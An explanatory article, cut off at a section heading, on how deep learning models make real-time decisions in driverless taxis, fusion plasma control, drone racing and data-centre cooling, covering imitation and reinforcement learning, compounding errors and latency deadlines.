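# Real-time decisions by deep learning models: how they work, how they fail and who answers for them

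## What real-time decisions by learned models are, and how they came into use

A learned model makes a real-time decision when its output has to arrive in time to change a situation as it unfolds. The model is usually a deep neural network. The situation may be traffic on a street, a hospital patient's condition, the behavior of plasma in a fusion reactor or the operation of a large building's cooling system. Driverless taxis are the most familiar example.

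Suppose one such car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 25 metres ahead. Cameras, and on many cars also radar and laser scanners, take new readings (sense). Software turns the readings into an account of what is where, how fast each thing is moving and where it may go next (estimate). The system uses that account to pick a steering angle and a braking force (choose), and the steering motor and brakes apply them (act). By then both the car and the pedestrian have moved, so the cycle repeats with new readings, many times a second.

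Neural networks now carry out much of this cycle. A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, sums the products, applies a simple nonlinear operation and passes the results on. A network with several layers is called "deep". To train the network, an algorithm compares its output with a desired output, or scores it, and then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the result. The algorithm repeats this over thousands or millions of examples.

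The trained function that turns what a system observes into what it does next is a policy. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a function $\pi$ from a state $s$ to a probability distribution over actions, and they grade a policy by the total cost it can expect to run up from that state onwards:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \text{average of } \big(\, l(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\, l(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2\, l(s_2, a_2) + \cdots \big)$$

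Here $l(s_0, a_0)$ is the cost of taking the first action $a_0$ in the starting state $s_0$, the later terms are the costs of the steps that follow, and $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, makes distant costs count for less. The formula sums costs over successive steps because the system runs in a closed loop, where each action changes the situation the model meets next. A car that steers slightly left gets a different view of the road a moment later and has to steer from there, whereas a program that mislabels a photograph doesn't change the next photograph it sees.

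Latency is the time from an event in the world to the system's response to it. The deadline is the latest moment at which a decision is still useful or safe, which depends on events outside the computer. In the example above, the car moves at about 13.9 metres a second. If the brakes can slow it by 7 metres per second every second, it needs about 13.8 metres to stop. That leaves about 11 metres, or 0.8 seconds, for everything that happens before the brakes start to slow the car. This is a hard deadline, meaning that a late answer is a failure however good it is. With a soft deadline, the answer loses value gradually. For example, a cooling plant that adjusts its fans a minute late wastes some electricity. Real-time decisions do not have to be fast, and the deadlines in the cases below run from a millisecond to five minutes.

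A consequential setting is one in which a wrong decision can injure or kill someone or cause another serious loss. Researchers started with video games largely because games require real-time decisions but are not consequential.

Some models act directly, as the car does. Others, such as a hospital program that warns a nurse of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), advise a person who must then act quickly. The difference matters for accountability because a person decides whether to act on the advice. It matters less when that person has no time to check the advice and can only follow or ignore it.

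### Why engineers moved to learned policies

Long before neural networks, engineers controlled machines in real time using hand-written rules or mathematical optimisation. Each method had problems at a different point in the cycle.

Rules failed mainly at perception. A rule such as "if the lane bends left, steer left" is easy to write, but it is very hard to define a lane by the brightness of individual pixels in rain, in low sun or under the shadow of trees. Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, observed that conventional vision systems often did well under certain conditions and poorly under others, partly because they processed images the same way whatever the road looked like. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), engineers at the chip maker NVIDIA, had the same complaint. They wrote in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* that their main motive was to avoid having to recognise human-chosen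 features, such as lane markings and guard rails, and then write many "if, then, else" rules about them.

Optimisation has a different problem, which is the time it takes. The standard method is model predictive control (MPC). At every step the controller measures the current state $s$ and then searches for the sequence of actions $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ that looks cheapest over the next $N$ steps:

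$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} l(x_k, u_k) + \bar{V}(x_N) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_0 = s, \;\; x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)$$

The function $f$ models the machine and predicts its next state, and $\bar{V}$ estimates the cost beyond the planning horizon. Engineers can add limits directly to the problem, such as a maximum motor torque. The controller applies the first action, discards the rest of the plan, measures again and solves the problem again.

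Model predictive control (MPC) works very well if there is time for it. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists what has to fit into each update on a robot: estimating the state, optimising the trajectory, checking the constraints and communicating the result. *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025) reports on a power tool that needed a new command every millisecond. Exact MPC consistently took longer than that, while a neural network that approximated it kept up.

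A trained policy avoids the search by passing the observation through its layers once to produce an action. It performs the same number of multiplications in easy and hard situations, whereas a search can take much longer on some states than on others. The heavy computation happens during training instead, when no deadline applies.

*An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of the trade, because it compares an MPC controller with a network trained to imitate it on the same machine. The controller must swing up and balance a Furuta pendulum, a rod that hangs from a rotating arm. The MPC optimiser plans the fastest possible swing-up but can produce only 1.4 answers a second, far too few to balance a falling rod. The network produces 1,000 a second. It recovers from the same range of starting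 positions as the optimiser, and on the physical pendulum it followed very similar paths.

But replacing an MPC controller with a network that imitates it has drawbacks. An MPC controller respects the limits that engineers write into it, at least as far as its model is accurate. Plain imitation doesn't guarantee this, so De Baecke and colleagues had to add a safety filter after the network to restore a guarantee. Engineers can retune an MPC controller by changing a number in the cost function, but to retune a trained policy they must generate new data and train again, unless they add a correcting controller, as this group did. And when a problem has two good solutions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, a network that learns from examples of both can settle on their average, which may not be a solution.

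MPC is not inherently safe either. According to the robotics textbook, an optimiser may pick actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them. Reiter and colleagues describe the strengths of the two approaches as nearly complementary. MPC suits machines that have a workable model but little data, while reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, guided by a score) suits settings that can supply a lot of data. Many researchers now combine the two, as does one of the systems described below.

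### From a van in the woods to a data centre

By the late 1980s, ALVINN, a neural network built by Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University, was steering a converted Chevrolet van. Its input was a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, an 8 by 32 grid from a laser range finder and one unit that recorded whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 outputs for different sharpnesses of turn and one output for road brightness. The network had roughly 37,000 weights. Collecting enough real road images was impractical, so Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 images from a road simulator.

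ALVINN drove a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunny autumn weather, at half a metre a second. A conventional program by another group at the university drove the same course about as accurately and twice as fast, on a more powerful computer. But once the simulator existed, ALVINN took only half an hour to train, while the conventional vision groups had needed many months of programming and tuning to reach a similar level. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that ALVINN later needed less than five minutes of watching a human driver.

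Pomerleau also examined the network's hidden units. After training on roads of one fixed width, they responded to whole roads in particular positions, but after training on roads of varying width, they responded to single edges. He concluded that the data, not the programmer, determine which image features matter. He saw this as an advantage, and it is one, but it also means that nobody chose those features and that different data would have produced different ones.

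For two decades, networks of this kind were too small and had too little training data to compete on difficult images. That changed in 2012 with *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, republished 2017), which described a network with 60 million parameters trained to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 classes. On test images, its best guess was wrong 37.5% of the time, and the right label was missing from its five best guesses 17.0% of the time. These error rates were considerably lower than those of any earlier method, though still high for use in a car. The network also learned its features during training instead of relying on ones designed by an engineer.

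Driving engineers used advances from ImageNet to improve the "estimate" step, although the ImageNet task itself has no deadline or closed loop. In the modular designs that *Arguing Machines* (2017) describes, deep learning handles only the initial interpretation of the scene, and other software plans and steers. In the alternative, an end-to-end system, a single network turns sensor readings into actions.

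Atari video games provided the first convincing demonstration that one could learn the "choose" step too, from raw images and without a teacher. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a network the pixels of the screen, the changes in score, a signal when a game ended and the list of legal moves. The network estimates a quantity $Q(s,a)$, the total future score (discounted for delay) that the player can expect after making move $a$ in situation $s$. Training pulls each estimate towards

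$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

that is, the points $r$ just earned plus the discounted value of the best move in the situation $s'$ that followed. Since successive frames are nearly alike, the group stored past experience and trained on random draws from the store. To play, the system computes $Q$ for every legal move and takes the largest. Some earlier designs needed a separate pass through the network for each move; this one produced the values of all of them, between 4 and 18 depending on the game, in one pass.

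With the same settings for every game, the method beat all earlier ones on six of seven games and a human expert on three. Two years later, *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reported results on 49 games. The network outscored previous learning methods on 43 and reached more than 75% of a professional player's level on over half. A few games stayed difficult for years, and according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), success across a set of 57 games came in 2020.

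This result has limited implications for cars because of how the network learned. At the start of training all its moves were random, and after the first million frames one in ten still was. It could also lose as many games as it needed to. Nobody can train a taxi that way on a public road. Researchers who later used reinforcement learning to control fusion plasmas and racing drones did the trial and error in simulators.

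NVIDIA's 2016 steering network learned by imitating a human driver, as ALVINN had, but with the additional data and computing power available 25 years later. DAVE, an earlier radio-controlled car developed by some of the same people, had averaged about 20 metres between crashes in complex surroundings. Bojarski and colleagues recorded about 72 hours of human driving and trained a nine-layer network with 250,000 parameters to reproduce the driver's steering from the camera image. A network trained only on good driving does not learn to recover from mistakes, and the car slowly drifts off the road. They therefore added artificially shifted and rotated images, labelled with the steering that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds. The system processed 30 frames a second in the test car.

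On a typical trip between two New Jersey towns, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, and on 10 miles of a divided highway the driver never had to take over. The 98% excludes lane changes and turns from one road to another, and the network controlled only the steering. In simulator tests, the group counted each human intervention as six seconds of lost autonomy. At that rate, 98% means one intervention every five minutes, which would have made the car useless as a taxi. It was still a remarkable research prototype, because the network had learned to detect the edges of roads without anyone labelling them. The group called for better ways to verify that such a network is robust.

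Google's data centres first used a learned model for advice on cooling and later let it control the cooling directly, and the engineers publicly explained why. From 2016, a system from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, recommended settings for fans, pumps and other cooling equipment, and human operators decided whether to apply them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that the recommendations had cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%. But the operators told DeepMind that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get the savings without that work.

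*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the 2018 version, which works on a five-minute cycle. It collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system discards actions in which it has low confidence, then picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use among those that satisfy the safety constraints. It sends that action to the data centre, where a local controller checks it again before applying it. Operators can take back control at any moment. Searching over actions with a learned model is much closer to MPC than to a single pass through a policy network, and five minutes is ample time for the search. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) reports a related system at Google that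 learned within a few hours to regulate the temperature and airflow of a server floor.

Average savings under direct control were about 30%. Gamble and Gao explain that they limited the system to a narrower range of settings than it might have used, accepting smaller savings in exchange for safety. This trade-off is easier in a cooling plant, where on-site rules can take over smoothly when anything looks wrong, than in a car, which has no equally safe state to return to in the middle of a junction.

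### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Companies have nevertheless put learned models in charge of large numbers of cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, gave 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 less than two years later, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, a Greek news report based on a company announcement. In September 2026 it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Waymo says little about the size of its fleet. Bloomberg's city-by-city estimates, relayed by a German-language blog in Der letzte Führerscheinneuling's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (2026), add up to at least 3,600 cars, a third of them in San Francisco. At the end of October the company was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage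 across five areas within a week, according to Lambert (2026) in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

The most reliable numbers come from California, where companies must file data with the state's utilities regulator. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars drive nearly half their miles in the state without a passenger, so ride counts understate how much driving the software does.

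In China the largest comparable figures come from Apollo Go, the taxi service of the internet company Baidu. Baidu (2026) reported 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first quarter of the year, or about a quarter of a million a week. Baidu also says that by August its cars had driven more than 350 million kilometres in autonomous mode, over 240 million of them with no safety driver aboard. Citing the company's quarterly results, 杨 (2026) reported in *百度Q3财报* that by the end of October the total distance in autonomous mode had passed 390 million kilometres and the service was present in 30 cities.

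In each of those kilometres, a taxi repeats the cycle of sensing, estimating, choosing and acting thousands of times, and people review at most a tiny fraction of its decisions before they take effect. This raises the questions of how reliable such decisions are and who is accountable when one does harm, both for taxis and for the medical, military and industrial systems that work in a similar way.

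## How a decision model is trained, and how small errors build up

How reliable a learned decision is depends first on how engineers trained the policy behind it, and they mostly use one of two methods. In imitation learning, a network learns to copy an expert's recorded decisions. In reinforcement learning, it tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and training shifts it towards the ones that score well. A policy trained either way can do very well on the training measure and still fail once it runs in a closed loop, though the reasons differ between the two methods.

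### Copying an expert

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavior cloning. Engineers record an expert and store each moment as a pair, the situation $s$ and the action the expert took. They then train a network to reproduce the expert's action in each recorded situation, and put the network in control. In a car, its output goes to the steering motor. ALVINN and NVIDIA's test car both learned roughly like this. The expert can also be a program. For example, the network that balanced the Furuta pendulum copied an optimiser.

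Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that demonstrating a task is often much easier than writing a rule to score it. A network that copies demonstrations also doesn't have to start with random actions.

The trouble starts when the network takes control. Ordinary training assumes that later inputs will come from the same source as the training examples, but a policy's own actions determine which inputs it gets. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, separate the quantity that training minimises from the one that matters in use:

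$$\text{in training: } \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s,\pi)] \qquad\qquad \text{in use: } \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi}}[\ell(s,\pi)]$$

Here $\ell(s,\pi)$ is the policy's error in state $s$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The left average is over $d_{\pi^*}$, the mix of states that the expert visits, and the right average is over $d_{\pi}$, the mix that the policy visits. If a small steering error puts a car half a metre closer to the kerb than the expert ever drove, the camera image may not resemble any training example. The next steering command is then more likely to be wrong, and it can push the car further from the expert's path.

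Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose that, averaged over the states the expert visits, the network picks a different action from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$. A run lasts $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. If $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon T^2$$

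The policy visits the same states as the expert until its first mistake, so the chance of any mistake during the run is at most $\varepsilon T$. After that mistake, the policy may perform badly for the rest of the run, which adds at most $T$ to its total loss. Multiplying these two bounds gives $\varepsilon T^2$.

At ten decisions a second, a minute of driving takes $T = 600$ decisions. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the network would get 0.6 of them wrong on average if they were separate test questions. In a closed loop, the bound allows an extra cost of $0.001 \times 600^2 = 360$, out of a possible 600.

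This worst case is a rather strange one. To reach 360, a policy would have to go wrong on the first step in 60% of runs and never recover, then make no mistakes in the other 40%. Its error rate on the expert's states would still be only 0.001, because a 60% error rate on one step averages out to 0.001 over 600 steps. Ross and Bagnell constructed an example that reaches the bound, so it can't be tightened without further assumptions.

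Ross and colleagues also quote a formula for the expected number of mistakes in a milder case:

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

The formula applies to a program that must keep repeating a "yes" or a "no" by copying its own last answer. One slip makes every later answer wrong until a second slip reverses it. With the same $\varepsilon$ and $T$, the formula gives about 126 mistakes, roughly 200 times as many as in the test with separate questions.

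Errors usually build up less in driving than in either example, because a car that drifts a few centimetres can normally steer back. So $\varepsilon T^2$ is an upper bound rather than a prediction. At this error rate, the bound is uninformative beyond 1,000 steps, where it exceeds the largest cost a run can have. But it shows that a low error rate on recorded driving is weak evidence about how a policy will drive.

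### Labelling the learner's own states

The obvious remedy is to collect training data in the states that the learner reaches. Ross and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recording.
2. That policy runs, and engineers record the states it reaches, including the bad ones.
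3. The expert labels each of those states with the action they would have taken there.
4. Engineers add the labelled states to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole collection and go back to step 2.

In the early rounds, the expert can take control part of the time, because the first policies make so many mistakes that they spend much of the run in states a better policy would never reach. After enough rounds, the developers keep the policy that performs best in a validation test.

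With enough rounds and enough data, and under some technical conditions on the error measure, this gives a guarantee that grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + \text{a constant}$$

The number $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If $u = 5$ and the error rate is again 0.001, the extra cost is at most $5 \times 600 \times 0.001 = 3$, plus the constant, compared with 360 before. However, $\varepsilon_N$, unlike $\varepsilon$, is the error of the best available policy on the states that the successive learners visited, which are more varied than the expert's and may be harder to fit.

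The guarantee also depends heavily on $u$. An expert can correct a car's drift within its lane in a second or two, so $u$ is small. But if the car has pulled out in front of a lorry, even an expert may be unable to recover. Then $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again, so the guarantee is weakest for the mistakes that matter most.

DAgger worked very well when mistakes were recoverable. Ross and colleagues tested it in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track floating in space that the kart could fall off at any point. A human demonstrated the steering, and a simple linear controller learned to choose a steering command five times a second from images of 25 by 19 pixels. With behavior cloning, the kart kept falling off however many laps the human added, because the laps were nearly alike and the controller learned little from them about recovering. After 15 rounds of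 DAgger, with about 1,000 labelled images per round, the kart never fell off.

A similar fault appeared in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The expert always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. A controller that copied it often got stuck against an obstacle, because no recording contained that situation. Controllers trained with DAgger learned to get free.

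It is safe to let a half-trained policy drive off the track in a game, but not on a public road. Paying an expert to label thousands of states is also expensive. NVIDIA's shifted and rotated camera images were a cheaper substitute because they simulated the view from a car that had strayed, without anyone having to steer it off course.

### How fast errors grow, and how robots are trained now

Theorists have since disputed how much of this growth is unavoidable. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no algorithm beats quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert throughout training. DAgger therefore can't improve on behavior cloning without an extra assumption, such as that mistakes are recoverable.

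Foster and colleagues reached a much more favourable result for behavior cloning. They assume that the expert always does the same thing in the same state, that the network can represent that expert, and that it is trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it more the less probability it gave to the expert's action. If the network also uses the same weights at every step, the upper limit on its extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. This is compatible with the earlier result, because quadratic growth remains possible when a policy may follow a separate rule at each step and data from one step don't help it learn the rule for the next. Driving networks don't normally work like that. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the share of the expert's score that the imitator lost did not rise as the runs got longer.

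The bounds so far count each action as either right or wrong, which makes little sense for a steering angle. If the expert steers 3.00 degrees and the network steers 3.02, even that small difference counts as an error, so $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 and the bound $\varepsilon T^2$ is useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measured the size of the deviation instead and found that it can grow exponentially. For example, a deviation of one millimetre that grows by 1% at each step reaches about 39 centimetres after 600 steps.

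The proof considers a learner whose data fit two possible machines, each with its own expert. Any simple policy that imitates the recorded expert well will destabilise one of the two, and the learner can't tell which machine it has. If the machine settles by itself after a disturbance, this problem affects smooth policies without elaborate randomness. If it doesn't, no method that learns only from recordings of the expert can guarantee avoiding this failure. In a simulation of a deliberately difficult system, sending no commands eventually did better than every learned policy.

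These are again worst cases. The walking robot that Foster and colleagues tested also had continuous actions, but it showed no such growth in errors. Simchowitz and colleagues object that the theory behind the optimistic result requires a kind of accuracy that a learner can't reach when a deterministic expert chooses among continuous actions. That objection seems right about the proof, but it doesn't account for the experimental result. The only way to find out whether errors will grow in a particular vehicle or robot is to run the policy in a closed loop.

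The exponential result also helps explain how engineers train robots today. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025), recent successes in imitation learning for robots have coincided with the use of generative networks, action chunks and carefully chosen expert data.

A generative network, such as a diffusion model, samples from the actions an expert might take, so it doesn't average a path to the left of an obstacle with one to the right. Simchowitz and colleagues found that a diffusion policy also accumulated less error than ordinary cloning on their difficult system, even though the expert had only one way of doing the task.

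With action chunking, the network predicts several actions at once and the robot carries them out before it takes another observation. Less feedback helps, according to Zhang and colleagues, because a slightly wrong policy can amplify its own errors each time it reacts to them, while in a machine that is stable by itself the errors shrink during the chunk. Many robot arms have this stability because a fast, conventional controller keeps the arm close to the position the network specified. In the simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, chunks of four and eight actions reduced the error further.

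Chunking also gives a slow network more time to compute, but it slows the machine's reactions. At ten actions a second, a chunk of eight lasts 0.8 seconds. In the earlier pedestrian example, that would use up all the time available before braking.

Zhang and colleagues show that if the machine is not stable by itself, the training data have to change. They add small random disturbances while the expert performs the task, so that the machine strays a little and the recording includes the expert's corrections. On one simulated running robot, this did about as well as methods that go back to the expert repeatedly. On a simulated humanoid, it was more dependable than DAgger. The method gives most of DAgger's benefit without repeatedly going back to the expert, but if the disturbances are kept small enough to be safe, the machine can learn to recover only from small errors.

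### Trial and error in a simulator

Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch between the expert's states and the learner's, because the policy trains on the states that its own actions produce. Engineers write a reward, a formula that scores each step, and connect the policy to a simulator. The policy acts, with some random variation, and the simulator returns the next state and the reward. Training then makes the actions that led to a high total reward more likely. Once the total reward stops improving, the engineers copy the policy onto the real machine. This step, called transfer, reintroduces a mismatch because the simulator is never an exact copy of the machine.

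In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues applied the method to the tokamak at the Swiss Plasma Center. A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold a very hot plasma for fusion research. Conventional control uses several controllers and a real-time estimate of the plasma's shape, and engineers have to redo much of the design for each new shape. The group replaced the controllers and the shape estimate with one network that turns magnetic and current measurements into voltages for all 19 control coils, 10,000 times a second.

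The reward compares properties such as the plasma's current, position and outline with their targets, converts each difference into a score between 0 and 1, and combines the scores into one number. If a simulated run breaks a limit, such as one on the current in a coil, the run stops and receives a large penalty. About 5,000 copies of the simulator ran in parallel, and training usually took one to three days.

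The method uses two networks, a policy and a critic. The critic estimates the future reward of an action, much as the Atari network did, and training shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates. Only the policy has to run on the tokamak, where it must make each decision within 50 microseconds, so the group kept it to about 266,000 parameters. The critic has no such time limit, so it can be nearly three times as large and keep a memory of earlier measurements. Training worked much worse when the group gave the critic the same simple design as the policy.

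To make the policy transfer to the real machine, Degrave and colleagues added realistic delays and noise to the simulated sensors and power supplies. They also varied properties that nobody can measure directly during a run, such as the plasma's electrical resistance, within ranges taken from past experiments. A policy that scores well under all these variations has a good chance of working with the true values. They used penalties to keep the policy away from conditions where they knew the simulator was inaccurate.

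The policy then controlled the real plasma without further changes to its weights. In the basic test, its typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes for the current and 0.75 centimetres for the outline, well within the 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres the group considered reasonable. It also stabilised a stretched plasma, which is much harder to control, and kept two separate plasmas in the chamber for a fifth of a second. These were short experiments on a single machine, and a conventional controller formed the plasma before the policy took over. The group left a formal analysis of the controller's robustness to future work. Even so, the policy made 10,000 successive decisions without a disastrous build-up of errors, which is a strong result for a network that had not been trained on the real machine.

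Drone racing made transfer harder, because small errors in an aerodynamic model matter a great deal at 100 km/h. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, built Swift, an autonomous drone that uses only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. One part of the system estimates where the drone is, partly by detecting the square gates that mark the course. The policy, a small network with two layers of 128 units, turns that estimate into thrust and rotation commands. Its reward is

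$$r = r_{\text{progress}} + r_{\text{view}} + r_{\text{smooth}} - r_{\text{crash}}$$

where the terms reward progress towards the next gate, keeping that gate in the camera's view and smooth commands, and the last subtracts a penalty for a crash.

Training ran for 100 million simulated steps and took 50 minutes on one workstation. The policy then flew the drone on the real course for about 50 seconds in total while an external motion-capture system recorded the drone's true position. From these flights the group built statistical models of the errors in the simulator and in the drone's own position estimates, added them to the simulator and trained the policy further.

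This correction was essential. In simulated tests with realistic errors, three alternative methods could not finish a lap, including one that relied on random variation, as the tokamak group had. Kaufmann and colleagues concede that the comparison was not entirely fair, because only Swift had learned from real flights. When they gave the other methods the same data on sensing errors, all three improved, but still only Swift finished reliably.

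Swift raced three human champions over three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates, after each human had practised on it for a week. It won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, 15 of 25 in all. An evenly matched racer would win at least that many about one time in five, so the win count alone does not establish that Swift was better. The times are more convincing, because Swift recorded the fastest race by half a second and its lap times varied less than the humans' did. It also reacted faster, with a latency of 40 milliseconds against an average of 220 for expert pilots, although the humans' cameras delivered four times as many images a second.

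The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) states, however, that the human champions won easily once someone altered the racecourse slightly. The report cites no source for this claim, and it cites a different paper for the race itself. The head-to-head races that Kaufmann and colleagues describe all took place on one course, so they neither confirm nor contradict the claim.

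The claim is plausible, though. Swift relies on a map of the course, and its corrections came only from flights on that course. Its designers say that it can fail if the lighting changes the look of the track. They also say that they never trained it to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots can hit something at full speed and carry on if the drone still flies. The humans had practised on the same course too, so the races tested both sides on a familiar task and don't show how either would handle a new one.

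### Faults that a good training score can hide

Training gives no weight to anything the reward omits, even if it matters, and will trade it away for a small gain in anything the reward includes. The reward for the racing drone Swift has no term for the opponent, so Swift flies for the fastest expected time in every situation. Kaufmann and colleagues say this may mean too much risk when it is ahead and too little when it is behind. Human pilots slow down when they have a clear lead. Of Swift's ten defeats, four followed a collision with the other drone and four a collision with a gate.

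Adding a term to the reward would not have been enough to fix this, because the policy's input doesn't include the opponent's position. It consists of the drone's own estimated state, the position of the next gate and the previous command. When the reward omits something, the sensors or the simulator often omit it too, so engineers need to check all three.

The tokamak group found and fixed an omission of this kind. When the current in a coil changed direction and the policy commanded too little voltage, the real power supply could get stuck at zero. The group added a reward term that penalized currents near zero, and the policy learned to apply more voltage as the current crossed zero. This worked because the group knew about the fault. Omissions can also be harmless. When Degrave and colleagues specified only the plasma's position and current, the policy produced a rounder shape that is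 naturally more stable. They recommend rewards that specify as little as possible, to leave the policy free to find such solutions. That is sensible for a research plasma but much riskier on a street, where many things matter and an unwelcome solution can kill someone.

Imitation learning can suffer from causal confusion, in which the network learns to rely on a cue that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. Foster and colleagues cite 2019 work on this problem by de Haan and colleagues as evidence that imitation from recordings can be unstable.

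A network can make very few errors on recorded driving and still fail in a car. Suppose a network receives the previous command as an input and decides ten times a second whether to accelerate or brake. In a minute of recorded driving, the human switches between the two pedals twice. A network that only repeats the previous command matches the human on 598 of 600 decisions, an error rate of about 0.003. The previous command predicts the next one so well because the human's reasons for braking usually last longer than a tenth of a second. But when the network drives the car, the previous command is its own, so if it starts by accelerating, it never brakes.

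DAgger would reveal this shortcut, because the expert would label state after state with "brake" while the learner kept accelerating. More recordings of the same sort would not, since the shortcut works equally well on all of them. Swift's policy also receives its previous command, but a drone that merely repeated it would hit a gate in the simulator and lose reward. DAgger and simulator training both expose the fault because the policy's own actions affect which states it is trained on.

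## Deciding before the deadline

A policy can be free of all these faults and still cause a crash because its answer comes too late. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when an obstacle appears 20 metres ahead, and its brakes can slow it by 7 m/s every second. If a time $\tau$ passes before the brakes take hold, the car reaches the obstacle at a speed of

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a\,(d - v\tau)}$$

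where $v$ is the initial speed, $a$ the braking and $d$ the distance to the obstacle. If the number under the root is negative, the car stops in time. If $v\tau$ is larger than $d$, the car hits the obstacle before it starts to brake.

| Delay | Travelled before braking | Left for braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.5 m | 18.5 m | stops with 2.4 m to spare |
| 0.5 s | 7.5 m | 12.5 m | impact at about 7 m/s |
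| 1.5 s | 22.5 m | none | impact at 15 m/s |

The deadline here is 0.26 seconds. With a delay of 0.30 seconds, only 0.04 seconds too long, the car hits the obstacle at nearly 3 m/s, because a braking car loses a lot of its speed in the last metre.

### Where the time goes

The delay has five parts. Sensing lasts until a camera or laser scanner has captured the event. Transfer is the time it takes to move the data between sensors, programs and computers. Inference is the time the neural networks take to run, and planning is the time it takes to pick a path, although an end-to-end system does both in one step. Actuation is the time the brakes or steering take to respond to a command.

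In some vehicles, passing messages between programs takes longer than inference. He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured a full-size driverless vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving program. The vehicle took 522 milliseconds on average to get from perception to a decision, and passing messages took 369 of those. Each program converted its data into a standard message format and copied it, and the next program had to unpack it. For the laser scanner, that meant 115,200 points per sweep, ten times a second.

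He and Shi let the programs read the sensor data from shared memory instead, which cut the average to 290 milliseconds. In the stopping example, this would lower the impact speed from 7.4 to 2.4 m/s without changing any neural network. The new method also discards old data. When a program falls behind, it gets only the newest complete frame, rather than having to work through every older frame first as it would with an ordinary queue.

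These figures measure the time to reach a decision and exclude the time the car takes to act on it. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) puts the steering response of a remotely driven car at about 270 milliseconds. The researchers got that figure by subtracting the other delays from the total, and it is for steering rather than braking, so it can't simply be added to the Autoware figure. But a brake that slow would miss the 0.26-second deadline even if the computer decided instantly.

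Data transfer also accounted for most of the delay on a much smaller vehicle. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) describes a model car that exchanged images and commands with a computer over Wi-Fi. The median delay from image to motor command was 59.5 milliseconds. The neural network took only 2.5 milliseconds of that, so a faster neural network would have made almost no difference.

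### Why the average is not enough

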